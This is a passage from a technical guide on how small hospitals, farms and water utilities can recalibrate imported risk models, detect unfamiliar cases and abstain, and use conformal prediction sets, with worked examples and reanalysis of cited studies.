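
Updating the intercept helps the hospital on average only if the true shift is larger than the standard error. The update removes the error caused by the shift but introduces a random one whose typical size is the standard error. With 500 cases, the model's odds have to be wrong by more than about 21% for the update to help, and with 100 cases by more than about 52%.

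With 20 septic patients in 400 admissions, the 20-bed hospital can estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.23. The shift of 1.56 in the earlier example is almost seven times as large, so recalibrating on one year of records would correct most of it. Recalibrating on the same records could easily make a model worse if its odds were only 10% off.

An update also changes which patients a given cut-off selects. After a shift of −0.76, a 10% cut-off selects patients whose old predicted risk was at least 19%. A ward that keeps the 10% cut-off will get fewer alerts, and staff should know this before the change.

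### Refitting the slope or the whole curve

With one year of data, the 20-bed hospital could estimate a perfectly calibrated model's slope at anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, even if the predictions were widely spread. If the hospital recalibrated the model with such an estimate and kept the average risk near 5%, a patient with a true risk of 30% could get a new prediction of 13% (at a slope of 0.5) or 55% (at a slope of 1.5).

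*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026) gives an example with somewhat more data. The model predicts which people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease within four years. In the group used to train it, 51% developed the disease, compared with 18% in a later group of 411. Bondade used half of the later group to recalibrate the model and tested it on the other 206 people.

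| Version | Calibration slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.72 | 0.140 |
| Intercept and slope refitted | 0.68 | 0.117 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.120 |

Both corrections improved the Brier score, probably because they lowered the average predicted risk. But they turned predictions that were too close to the average into ones that were too extreme, especially with isotonic regression. The original calibration slope was above 1, which means the predictions were underconfident, although the paper calls them overconfident. After the intercept and slope were refitted, the 95% interval for the slope was 0.45 to 1.00, so the remaining error could be large or close to zero.

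Isotonic regression sorts the cases by predicted risk and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as predicted risk rises. Suppose five patients, from lowest to highest predicted risk, have the outcomes no, no, yes, no, yes. The method averages the third and fourth, giving risks of 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. In any sample, everyone ranked below the lowest-ranked patient with the outcome gets a risk of zero. With only 20 septic patients, that group could be large, and a nurse might reasonably take a risk of zero as permission to stop checking.

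### Refitting the whole model

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, compared three of these corrections at different sample sizes. They fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to four later surveys of 10,520 to 19,336 students each. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four surveys.

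With 250 local cases, including about 19 to 27 reported suicide attempts, refitting the whole model lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, updating only the intercept gave better ranking and a better Brier score than refitting. Even with stronger penalties on large weights, the refitted model did worse.

The next table shows how often each method, using 1,000 local cases, brought the calibration intercept within 0.10 of zero and the slope to between 0.90 and 1.10.

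| Correction | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Whole model | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

With 2,000 cases, the intercept update succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. These rates are probably too high for a single update, because each repetition combined predictions from five updates, whose errors partly cancel. By the formula above, a single intercept update with 1,000 cases and 100 events would come within 0.10 of the right value only about two-thirds of the time.

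The intercept update did best partly because the score's slope was already close to 1 in every survey. In 2021 its intercept was also close to 0, so updating only added random variation.

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, similarly recommended simple updates, with refitting only when the sample is relatively large. Even then, they advised pulling the new weights towards the values from simple recalibration. Vergouwe (2017) warned that re-estimating all the weights from a limited sample can make predictions worse than leaving the model unchanged, because it discards what the source data showed about the relative importance of the inputs.

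A site might also consider not importing a model. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables, and they can make predictions from a new table of local records without being fitted to it. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three such models with a penalized logistic regression in a preregistered simulation, so the true risk of every patient was known.

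The foundation models' calibration slopes matched the regression's, within preset margins, in 36 or 37 of the 48 main scenarios. The foundation models were clearly better only with 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, their calibration error was clearly lower than the regression's in 25% to 38% and clearly higher in none. The gains came mostly in small samples with many inputs, which are what many small operators have.

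But a better start does not ensure good calibration. Even with 3,000 patients, the regression and the two better foundation models came close to the true risks in only 63% to 83% of samples when the outcome rate was 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% when the rate was 3%. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did much worse, apparently because its default temperature of 0.9 made its predictions too extreme.

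### Why 500 cases can help and 100 can do harm

Ebrahim also recalibrated the models with 100 or 500 local cases. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual risk before and after refitting the intercept and slope. The first two rows come from the simulation and the others from real patients.

| Test | Local cases | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, 10% outcome rate, foundation model given 500 patients | 100 | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
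| No shift, 3% outcome rate, regression fitted to 200 patients | 500 | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Death or dependency after a stroke, rate 80% at the source and 55% at the target | 500 | 20–22 points | 1.4–2.3 points |
| Death from sepsis, rate 4.9% at the source and 19% at the target | 500 | 12–14 points | 2.5–3.3 points |

In the last two rows, the change in outcome rate had worsened the calibration of every model, old and new, and recalibrating on 500 local cases corrected most of the problem. In the first row, the model was already reasonable and the local sample contained only about ten events, so recalibration mostly added noise. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes. When a model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, recalibrating on even 500 local cases increased the gap by up to 1.1 points.

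The figure of 500 doesn't apply to every site. At each target's event rate, 500 cases would include about 275 events in the stroke data, 95 in the sepsis data and 25 at the 20-bed hospital. To estimate the intercept as precisely as in the sepsis data, the hospital would need about 1,600 admissions, or four years of records. The results on real patients were also exploratory, and a goodness-of-fit test still found miscalibration in 37% to 100% of samples after recalibration, depending on the outcome.

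A study from Tennessee seems to show that far more data is needed. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examined an urban academic hospital and two mostly rural hospitals in the same network. All three used LACE+, a score for the risk of unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge.

| Hospital | AUROC | Cases available | Cases required by the guideline |
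|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 0.63 | 42,303 | 14,244 |
| Larger rural | 0.68 | 3,187 | 16,461 |
| Smaller rural | 0.56 | 905 | 15,299 |

The researchers recalibrated the score on one year's patients and tested it on the next year's. A correction fitted at the urban hospital worked less well at the rural ones. Corrections fitted to each rural hospital's own patients came closer to ideal calibration but varied more. Pooling all three hospitals' patients changed little, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them.

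The available case counts are averages over three separate years. Combining those years would give the rural hospitals 9,562 and 2,715 cases, still far below the guideline.

However, the guideline gives the number of cases needed to measure a model's performance precisely. Riley and colleagues, who developed it, state that their guidance on validation samples doesn't address updating a model. The requirement is probably so high here because LACE+ separates patients poorly, which bunches its predictions and makes the slope hard to measure. Improving the predictions can take far fewer cases. If 10% of patients at the smaller rural hospital had the outcome, 905 cases would give the intercept a standard error of 0.11, and updating the intercept would help on average if the model's odds were wrong by more than about 12%. The hospital could therefore have enough data to improve its model but not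 enough to show that the slope is right.

### Copied and synthetic patients

Brown and colleagues also tried to reach the required sample size by oversampling, which draws the same local patients repeatedly. To get from 905 cases to 15,299, each patient has to appear about 17 times. If a hospital copies every patient 17 times, the outcome rate and the best-fitting intercept and slope stay exactly the same, but the software treats the copies as new patients and reports a standard error about four times too small. Drawing the copies at random also adds a little noise.

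Synthetic data are invented patient records, generated by a program that has learned the patterns in real ones. A program trained only on 905 local patients can't add information about the hospital beyond what those patients' records contain. Training it on records from several hospitals can bring in outside information, but so can pooling the real records.

The study's main results seem to differ from the abstract's conclusion that synthetic data from deep-learning methods improved calibration most. The researchers used intensive care records from many US hospitals, grouped by region and size, to simulate networks with one main site and three satellites. The table covers the five groups that had fewer cases than the guideline required. Each figure is the distance of the calibration intercept and slope from their ideal values of 0 and 1, so lower is better.

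| Group | Main site's correction | Local data | Copied local data | All sites pooled | Best of three synthetic methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, main site | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.24** | 0.29 |
| Northeast, satellite 1 | 0.90 | **0.21** | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Northeast, satellite 2 | 1.07 | **0.20** | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Northeast, satellite 3 | 0.98 | **0.50** | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
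| South, satellite 3 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.78 | **0.16** | 0.39 |

Real data, local or pooled, gave the lowest figure in every row, even though the last column favors the synthetic methods by showing the best of three. A hospital wouldn't know in advance which one that was, and a poor choice could give a much worse result, such as the 2.40 that the worst synthetic method scored at the Northeast's third satellite. As expected, copying patients made almost no difference.

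Synthetic data did better in a second experiment with randomly chosen hospitals, where one deep-learning method had the lowest error at three of eight sites, though at one of them by only 0.01. Brown and colleagues also report good results from mixing synthetic and copied patients in two Northeast groups, but their main tables don't include these results. The evidence is mixed, and they call for more research on when to use each method.

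Local data can also be unreliable, as the last row of the table shows. The southern satellite had 3,242 local cases, but using them gave much worse calibration than using the main site's correction. This group grew to 5,840 patients the following year, which supplied the test data, so the mix of patients or hospitals may have changed.

### Partial pooling

A site with few outcomes doesn't have to choose between its own data and everyone's. Partial pooling combines the local estimate with the average from other sites and gives the local estimate more weight when it is precise. For the intercept, the formula is

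combined shift = w × local shift + (1 − w) × average shift elsewhere

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the local shift and τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts between sites. Suppose other small hospitals needed an average shift of −0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the local estimate is −0.76.

| Local sample | Weight of the local estimate | Combined shift |
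|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 6 events | 34% | −0.45 |
| 500 cases, 30 events | 72% | −0.63 |

If sites differ more, other sites' results are less informative and the local estimate gets more weight. For the aneurysm model that de Winkel and colleagues tested in 14 studies, the calibration intercept ranged from −1.40 to 0.75, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. At that value, even the 100-case estimate would get a weight of 67%. The standard deviation is hard to estimate from three or four sites. The average should come from places that resemble the target.

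Ordinary pooling weights each hospital by its number of patients, so the smaller Tennessee hospital had less than 3% of the influence on a pooled correction. Partial pooling treats each hospital as a separate unit. An analyst can also use partial pooling for the slope, pulling an uncertain local estimate towards the average at other hospitals.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated several other ways of using outside data. When the two populations were the same, adding outside data raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 with the smallest samples, but by less than 0.01 with samples four times as large. When the populations differed, the best method depended on the kind of shift. Updating the intercept worked well if only the outcome rate had changed. If the mix of patients and the relation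 between an input and the outcome had also changed, the typical calibration slope after an intercept update was about 0.75. Refitting the slope too brought it close to 1 typically, but results from individual samples ranged from about 0.72 to 1.29.

The researchers preferred a method that some of them had developed earlier. It fits a model to all the data and gives more weight to outside patients who resemble the local ones. It was steadier than refitting the slope, but its typical slope under the combined shift was still only 0.81. When the populations barely overlapped, it gave the outside patients no weight and did no better than a model fitted to local data alone.

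For partial pooling of an intercept, each site only has to share its estimated shift and standard error. Federated training extends this idea to whole models when hospitals can't share patient records. A coordinator sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it further on its own records and returns the updated parameters, which the coordinator averages before starting the next round. If the coordinator weights each site by its number of patients, the largest hospital dominates the average just as it dominates pooled data. A small site will usually still need to recalibrate the model afterwards.

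### Choosing a correction and testing it

A small operator can choose a correction in this order.

1. Correct errors in the inputs and the outcome definition, then measure the original model. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats earlier guidance not to update a model before measuring its performance on the new data.
2. If there are no linked outcomes, adjust for the outcome rate only when the average local prediction shows that an adjustment is needed.
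3. If the estimated intercept shift is at least twice its standard error, refit the intercept. If it is smaller, use partial pooling or leave the model alone.
4. Refit the slope as well only if its 95% interval excludes 1 and the sample has roughly 100 events or more.
5. Consider isotonic regression or a full refit only with several hundred events and clear evidence that simpler corrections fail, such as an input whose effect differs locally.

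The numbers in steps 3 to 5 are rough guides. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a more formal alternative, a closed testing procedure. The procedure first tests whether a fully refitted model fits the local data significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, the procedure keeps the original. Otherwise it tests the intercept update and then the update of intercept and slope against the refitted model, and keeps the simplest version that does not fit significantly worse.

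With few events, such tests often miss real errors and so tend to favor the original model. Ebrahim tried a related rule that recalibrates a model if one test finds a problem, then flags it if a second test still finds one. About 87% of the flags were correct, but only about half of the recalibrated models without a flag were adequately calibrated.

The site then has to test the corrected model on cases it did not use to fit the correction. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 after refitting both. Refitting both always gives exactly these values on the cases used for the fit, whether or not the corrected model will work on new patients.

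Splitting a small sample in half wastes data, so cross-validation is usually better. The 20-bed hospital could divide its 400 admissions into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every admission has served as a test case. Each patient's admissions should all go into the same part. The hospital would then use the Brier score or log loss to compare the original and corrected predictions on these test cases, and fit the final correction to all 400 admissions.

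Cross-validation can't show whether the correction will last, because all the cases come from the same period. The hospital should run the old and corrected versions silently on the next year's patients. That year will add about 20 septic patients, which is too few to detect a small difference between the versions but probably enough to reveal a correction that moved the average predicted risk far in the wrong direction.

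## Detecting unfamiliar cases and declining to answer

Recalibration corrects a model's predictions on average, but the model may still have no sound basis for predicting some individual cases. Abstention means the system gives no prediction for such a case and refers it to a person. The answer rate is the share of cases the system does predict. Abstention can make a hidden failure visible, but only if the system can detect the cases it is likely to get wrong.

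### Three reasons for doubt

| Reason | Example | Signal | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case is unlike the training data | A plastic main, when the source operator had only cast iron | Distance to the training data | Outcomes from similar cases, or a person's judgement |
| The available data can't settle the question | A leak in either of two streets would lower the pressure at the only gauge by the same amount | Several models or explanations fit the data about equally well | Another measurement or more training data |
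| The outcome is inherently uncertain | Of ten cows with identical readings, three become infected | A predicted risk well away from 0% and 100%, from a model that is calibrated locally | Nothing before the outcome; staff have to weigh the costs |

A predicted risk alone doesn't show whether data supports it. If a model gives a pipe a 50% risk of breaking, half of such pipes may break, or the source operator may have had no such pipes. A low predicted risk can be just as poorly supported.

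### Range and availability checks

The simplest method is to check each input before the model runs. The software stores the lowest and highest value of every input in the source data, the allowed codes and the maximum age of a measurement. It declines a case if a value breaks these limits or an important input is missing. With this rule, the clinic that didn't test D-dimers would have received no predictions.

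These checks compare one field at a time, so they can pass an unfamiliar combination, such as an 80-year-old plastic pipe when the source's only pipes that old were iron. Meyer and Pebesma (2021) point out in *Predicting into unknown space?* that minimum and maximum values miss such combinations, as well as gaps in the middle of a range.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models fitted to the same problem in slightly different ways, for example on different random samples of the source data. If 20 models estimate a patient's risk at between 8% and 11%, the source data largely determine the prediction. If their estimates range from 2% to 40%, the prediction depends heavily on which model is used, and the system can decline the case.

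Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can agree and still be wrong. In a random forest fitted to pipes up to 100 years old, every tree treats a 150-year-old pipe exactly like a 100-year-old one, so the trees agree just as closely about the older pipe despite having no data on pipes of that age. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulated map of Europe, the places where 500 trees disagreed most were not the places with the largest errors. The members of an ensemble are also trained on the same source data, so they can all learn the same shortcut.

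### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often fit a model to a few field samples and then use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma proposed also mapping the model's area of applicability, which is where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the model's cross-validation error to apply on average. They expect their five-step method to work for data other than maps, but call for further studies.

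1. Standardize each input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant inputs count for little.
3. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
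5. Calculate the same index for every training case, using the nearest training case from a different cross-validation fold (one of the parts into which cross-validation splits the data). The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which are values above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles.

A new case with an index above the threshold is outside the area. Suppose a pipe model has two inputs. Age has a standard deviation of 20 years and an importance of 3, and pressure has a standard deviation of 10 metres and an importance of 1. The average distance between training pipes is 3.8. The training pipes' index values have a Q1 of 0.08 and a Q3 of 0.20, so values above 0.38 are outliers. The highest value that is not an outlier is 0.36, which becomes the threshold.

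| | Pipe A | Pipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Age and pressure | 65 years, 55 m | 90 years, 45 m |
| Nearest training pipe | 70 years, 50 m | 70 years, 50 m |
| Weighted difference in age | 3 × 5/20 = 0.75 | 3 × 20/20 = 3 |
| Weighted difference in pressure | 1 × 5/10 = 0.5 | 1 × 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Distance | √(0.75² + 0.5²) = 0.90 | √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04 |
| Dissimilarity index | 0.90/3.8 = 0.24 | 3.04/3.8 = 0.80 |
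| Result | Inside: predict | Outside: decline |

In 972 simulated mapping tasks, errors inside the area of applicability were on average about the same as in cross-validation, and errors outside it were much larger. In the case Meyer and Pebesma describe in detail, the root-mean-square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The error for the whole map was 0.10, which implies that only about 3% of the map lay outside the area.

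This was a favourable test because the simulated outcome depended almost entirely on the model's inputs, so unfamiliar conditions were the main source of error. Even then, the index predicted the size of the error poorly within the area, where estimates based on it had an average R-squared of 0.21. Meyer and Pebesma call the area a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee of them.

The threshold also depends on how the developers choose the folds. When the training points were clustered, random folds gave a low cross-validation error and a small area, while leaving out whole clusters gave a higher error and a much larger area. For an imported model, each fold should be a whole site. With random folds, the threshold would reflect how similar cases at the same site are, so the system might decline nearly every case at a new site.

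Because the index uses only the nearest training case, one bad record can distort it. If the source data include one temperature entered in Fahrenheit, local patients with the same error could look familiar. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, instead count the training cases within the threshold distance. In two simulations, error estimates based on this count had an R-squared of 0.74 and 0.71, compared with 0.57 and 0.40 for estimates based on the index. Where the count was low, errors were larger than in cross-validation, even inside the area.

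Both measures are available in CAST, a free software package. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) warn in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* that the package's error estimates reflect only how well the training data cover a case, not other sources of uncertainty. The calculation requires the training records, so the source operator or vendor will usually have to build it into the product.

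### Tests on patient records

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing unfamiliar cases. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared 24 methods on two collections of intensive care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The table shows how well one of the better methods separated familiar from unfamiliar patients. This method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the patient is unfamiliar.

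| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.97 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 |
| MIMIC-IV, first admitted to the cardiovascular unit | First admitted to other units | 0.79 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.57 |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnic groups | 0.55 |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.50 |

The autoencoder flagged patients from the other collection as unfamiliar almost perfectly, but after training on older patients, it flagged younger ones little or no better than chance. A range check on age would have caught all of them. The autoencoder combines many inputs, and most of a 60-year-old's measurements also occur in people over 70.

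Detecting another hospital's patients almost perfectly isn't very useful for abstention either. The target hospital already knows that its patients aren't from the hospital that supplied the training data, and a system that declined them all would never give an answer there. Many good predictions would be lost. Pike's models, for example, still ranked patients well at the eICU hospitals.

Some detection methods did worse than chance. Two of the three types of neural network were more confident about unfamiliar patients than familiar ones when trained on MIMIC-IV, so a rule that declined low-confidence cases would have declined familiar patients more often than unfamiliar ones. *CURE-OOD* (2026) describes a similar reversal in models that predict survival from medical scans. Many detection scores are based on the assumption that a large output means a familiar case, but in a survival model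 a large output means high risk. Scans made with unfamiliar settings tended to get higher predicted risks, so they were scored as more familiar.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured whether a method recognized unfamiliar cases, but not whether the model was wrong about them. Finding a model's errors is a separate task, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for unfamiliar cases were generally less suitable for it.

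### Tests on chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested error detection directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. A network reports a finding, such as an enlarged heart, when its score for that finding exceeds a threshold chosen at the NIH. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold.

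On 3,000 X-rays from Hanoi, the DenseNet-121 network reported 1,160 findings, of which 57% were wrong. The researchers worked out how many wrong findings would remain if the system kept only half, chosen either by the margin or by a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced the network. When using saliency maps, they kept the findings whose maps were most concentrated on the chest. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

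| How the system chooses 580 findings to withhold | Wrong findings withheld | Correct findings withheld | Wrong findings still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 328 | 252 | 328 |
| Smallest margin | 412 | 168 | 244 |
| Saliency map least concentrated on the chest | 365 | 215 | 292 |

About 71% of the findings with small margins were wrong, so withholding them was better than withholding findings at random. But 42% of the remaining findings, which the network was most confident about, were still wrong.

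Saliency maps did worse than the margin in Hanoi, and at the NIH, using them to choose which findings to keep was slightly worse than keeping every finding. Combining the maps with confidence didn't help. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi such findings were more often right. A rule combining maps and confidence that was fitted at the NIH therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi.

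A system that withholds only doubtful findings can't correct the findings it misses. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected only one of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs). The margin also gives some warning of missed findings, because their scores tend to be closer to the threshold than those of correct negatives. But the network still ranked edema cases well, with an AUROC above 0.82, so using local outcomes to choose a new threshold would address the problem more directly than referring every negative close to the threshold.

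### Errors that inputs can't reveal

None of these scores can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The two farms described earlier had identical readings, so a cow on Farm B is as far from the training data as her counterpart on Farm A, and each member of an ensemble predicts the same risk for both cows.

The system would therefore answer for the same cows on both farms, although most of the cows it labeled high-risk on Farm B were healthy. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because it would remove the same cows on both farms. Meyer and Pebesma make a related point about missing inputs. If soil affects pipes but isn't in the model, it isn't in the dissimilarity index either, so a pipe in unusually corrosive soil can lie well inside the area of applicability.

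### When to dig for a leak

Water utilities have a strong reason to want abstention, because digging in the wrong place is expensive. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides a network into zones, looks for the one with the leak, and recommends a dig only if the evidence passes six checks (*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*).

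When pressure readings change, the system tests several explanations: a leak in any zone, unusually high demand, a faulty sensor, a wrongly set valve, or nothing that needs action. It simulates each one in a hydraulic model of the network and compares the result with the sensor readings. It then calculates the probability of each explanation, penalizing those that can fit almost any readings. The table shows the checks in the main test.

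| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Existence | A leak is the most probable explanation, and all possible leaks together have a probability of at least 50% |
| Region | The suspected area has no more than 60 pipe junctions |
| Margin | The best explanation is at least 12 percentage points more probable than the next |
| Alternatives | The next explanation has a probability of at most 20% |
| Fit | The simulated leak matches the readings to within three times the sensor noise |
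| Safety | The recommendation doesn't imply an unsafe operation |

The checks on the margin and the alternatives address the second reason for doubt, that the data can't determine the answer. If these checks fail, the system can request readings where the remaining explanations differ most.

A language model can also veto a recommendation, but it can't approve one that fails a check. It rejected all 16 sets of evidence that the researchers had corrupted in ways its instructions described. It missed nearly all of another 64 sets with different contradictions, but rejected 49 of them when told to look for any inconsistency. The main results don't depend on the language model.

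The researchers tested the system on a simulated network, on L-Town (a public benchmark from a leak detection competition) and on repair records from a Chinese city they call City D. The second column shows how often the system's best guess was right when it had to name a zone for every leak.

| Test | Best guess right | Digs recommended | Digs in the right zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, 550 events including 300 leaks | 82% of leaks | 223 | 214 (96%) |
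| L-Town, 33 leaks | 15% | 4 | 4 |
| City D, 194 repairs | 14% | 5 | 3 |

The first test was the easiest, because the same hydraulic model produced and interpreted the readings. In a larger set of simulated events, the system recommended a dig for 50 of the 250 events that weren't leaks when it considered only leaks, but for one when it also considered other explanations.

For L-Town, the competition's organizers generated the readings with a network model that differed by up to 10% from the one the system used. The system's best guess was right for only five of the 33 leaks. It recommended digs for four of those five and declined to recommend any for the other 29 leaks. This is a good result, but because the system made only four recommendations, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 40% to 100%.

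The evidence that six checks are better than a single threshold is weaker. On L-Town, choosing the four events with the highest leak probability gave three correct digs, so the two methods differed by one leak. In City D, both got three of five right. On the simulated network, a threshold fitted to known outcomes was right in 160 of 161 cases, and the checks were right in 140 of 143. The main advantage of the checks is that they don't need known outcomes, which a small utility seldom has.

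### Why pressure could not locate most small leaks

Mu and colleagues used real repair locations from City D but simulated the pressure readings. Half of the leaks lost less than about 0.1 litres a second. At the junction a leak affected most, the typical pressure change was 0.0023 metres of water, while the assumed sensor noise was 0.15 metres, about 65 times as large. They considered a signal strong enough to act on only if the change was at least three times the noise, or 0.45 metres.

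Even with a gauge at all 541 junctions, only one of the 194 leaks would have reached that level at any single gauge. Combining all the gauges optimally and averaging over several nights (typically five) would have raised the number to 17. Averaging for longer at one gauge is impractical because noise falls only with the square root of the number of readings. A typical leak would need (0.45/0.0023)² nights, or about 38,000, which is over a century.

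A better algorithm can't recover information that the pressure readings don't contain, but the utility could measure flow instead. A leak raises the flow into its district by the full amount of the leak, however little it changes the pressure. Assuming that flow meters in all 15 districts have an uncertainty of 0.1 litres a second per night, the researchers found that this method gave an answer for 85 of the 194 leaks and identified the right district each time. Under other assumptions about the meters, it gave an answer for between 29% and 56% of leaks, and those answers were right at least 98% of the time. A crew with listening equipment could then search the identified district.

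These flows were simulated too, and nobody has tested the system on live data from a utility. The system also needs a hydraulic model. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, point out that utilities often don't know the exact diameter, roughness or elevation of their pipes, and that few have real-time data on demand. A village utility may therefore be unable to use the system.

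### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that digging in the wrong place costs $5,000, and that referring a case to a listening crew costs $500 and always leads to the leak. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $5,000. This is below $500 only if p is above 90%. The general rule is to answer when

p > 1 − (cost of a referral)/(cost of a wrong answer)

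The next table applies these invented costs to the three tests and compares the system with referring every case.

| Test | Answers per 100 events | Wrong answers per 100 events | Saving per 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | 40.5 | 1.6 | About $12,000 |
| L-Town | 12.1 | 0 | About $6,000 |
| City D | 2.6 | 1.0 | A loss of about $4,000 |

The rule applies to each case rather than to the average. When Mu and colleagues kept only the checks on existence and fit, digs rose from 391 to 548 across 850 simulated events, and accuracy fell from 94% to 81%. These figures imply that only about half of the 157 additional digs were in the right zone. At these costs, a utility should refer all 157 cases, even though it might accept an average accuracy of 81%.

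Suppose a hospital considers missing a case of sepsis as bad as making a doctor review 200 charts, and treating a patient needlessly as bad as making a doctor review five. The system should call a patient low-risk only below a risk of 1/200, or 0.5%, and raise an alarm only above 1 − 1/5, or 80%. It should refer everyone in between to a doctor. In the earlier example with widely spread predictions, 95% of patients had a predicted risk between 0.5% and 20%, so the system would refer nearly everybody. The model could help the doctor decide whose chart to read first, but the doctor would still have to read nearly all of them.

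All these calculations need the real chance of being right at the target site, not the model's own confidence.

### What a low answer rate means for a small operator

A utility with 20 leaks a year and City D's answer rate of 2.6% would get a recommendation about once every two years. It would still need a crew and equipment for the other leaks, and would have to maintain the sensors and the hydraulic model.

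A utility could hardly check the system's accuracy either. It would need 29 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that more than 90% of the system's answers are right. In L-Town, the system gave four answers for 33 leaks over two years, so at that rate the check would take more than 14 years.

The answers may also come in the cases where they are least useful. The four L-Town leaks that the system located were all large and sudden, the kind that customers are most likely to report. An operator should therefore ask the vendor for both the accuracy and the answer rate, with separate figures for small leaks or unusual patients. If the answer rate is too low, a less specific answer may be more useful than none. City D could use its flow meters to identify the district for 44% of leaks, and prediction sets similarly give a list of possible outcomes instead of a single one.

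## Prediction sets and how well their guarantees hold at a new site

A prediction set lists the outcomes that remain plausible for a case, such as "lead or copper" for a buried pipe. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the true outcome in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage, which is often 90%. The method appeals to small operators because it works with any model and, in theory, with very few local cases. But the guarantee holds only on average across cases, and it fails if the new cases differ from those used to set the threshold for including an outcome.

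### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a finished model and some cases with known outcomes that weren't used to train it. Researchers call these calibration cases, although here the cases are used to set a threshold, not to correct the model's probabilities. Suppose a utility digs up 50 randomly chosen service lines and wants 90% coverage. The steps follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

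1. Score each calibration case by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If a line was copper and the model gave copper 75%, the score is 0.25.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. Here the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score. Suppose it is 0.70.
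3. For a new case, score every possible outcome in the same way and list those at or below the threshold. Here, that means every material with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model assigns an unexamined line probabilities of 48% for lead, 40% for copper and 12% for plastic, the set is "lead or copper". For a numerical prediction, such as the length of an operation, the score can be the absolute error, and the set is then the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

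The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new line with any calibration line would not change the probabilities. Random draws from the same network in the same period meet this condition. The new line's score is then equally likely to take any of 51 places in the order. In 46 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the set has a 46/51 (90.2%) chance of containing the true material. A worse model would produce higher scores and a higher threshold, so its sets would be larger but equally likely to contain the true material.

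### Thresholds set at the source

An operator without local outcomes might use the source operator's threshold, which reflects the size of the model's errors at the source. If errors are larger at the new site, more true outcomes fall outside the prediction sets, but the software still reports 90% coverage.

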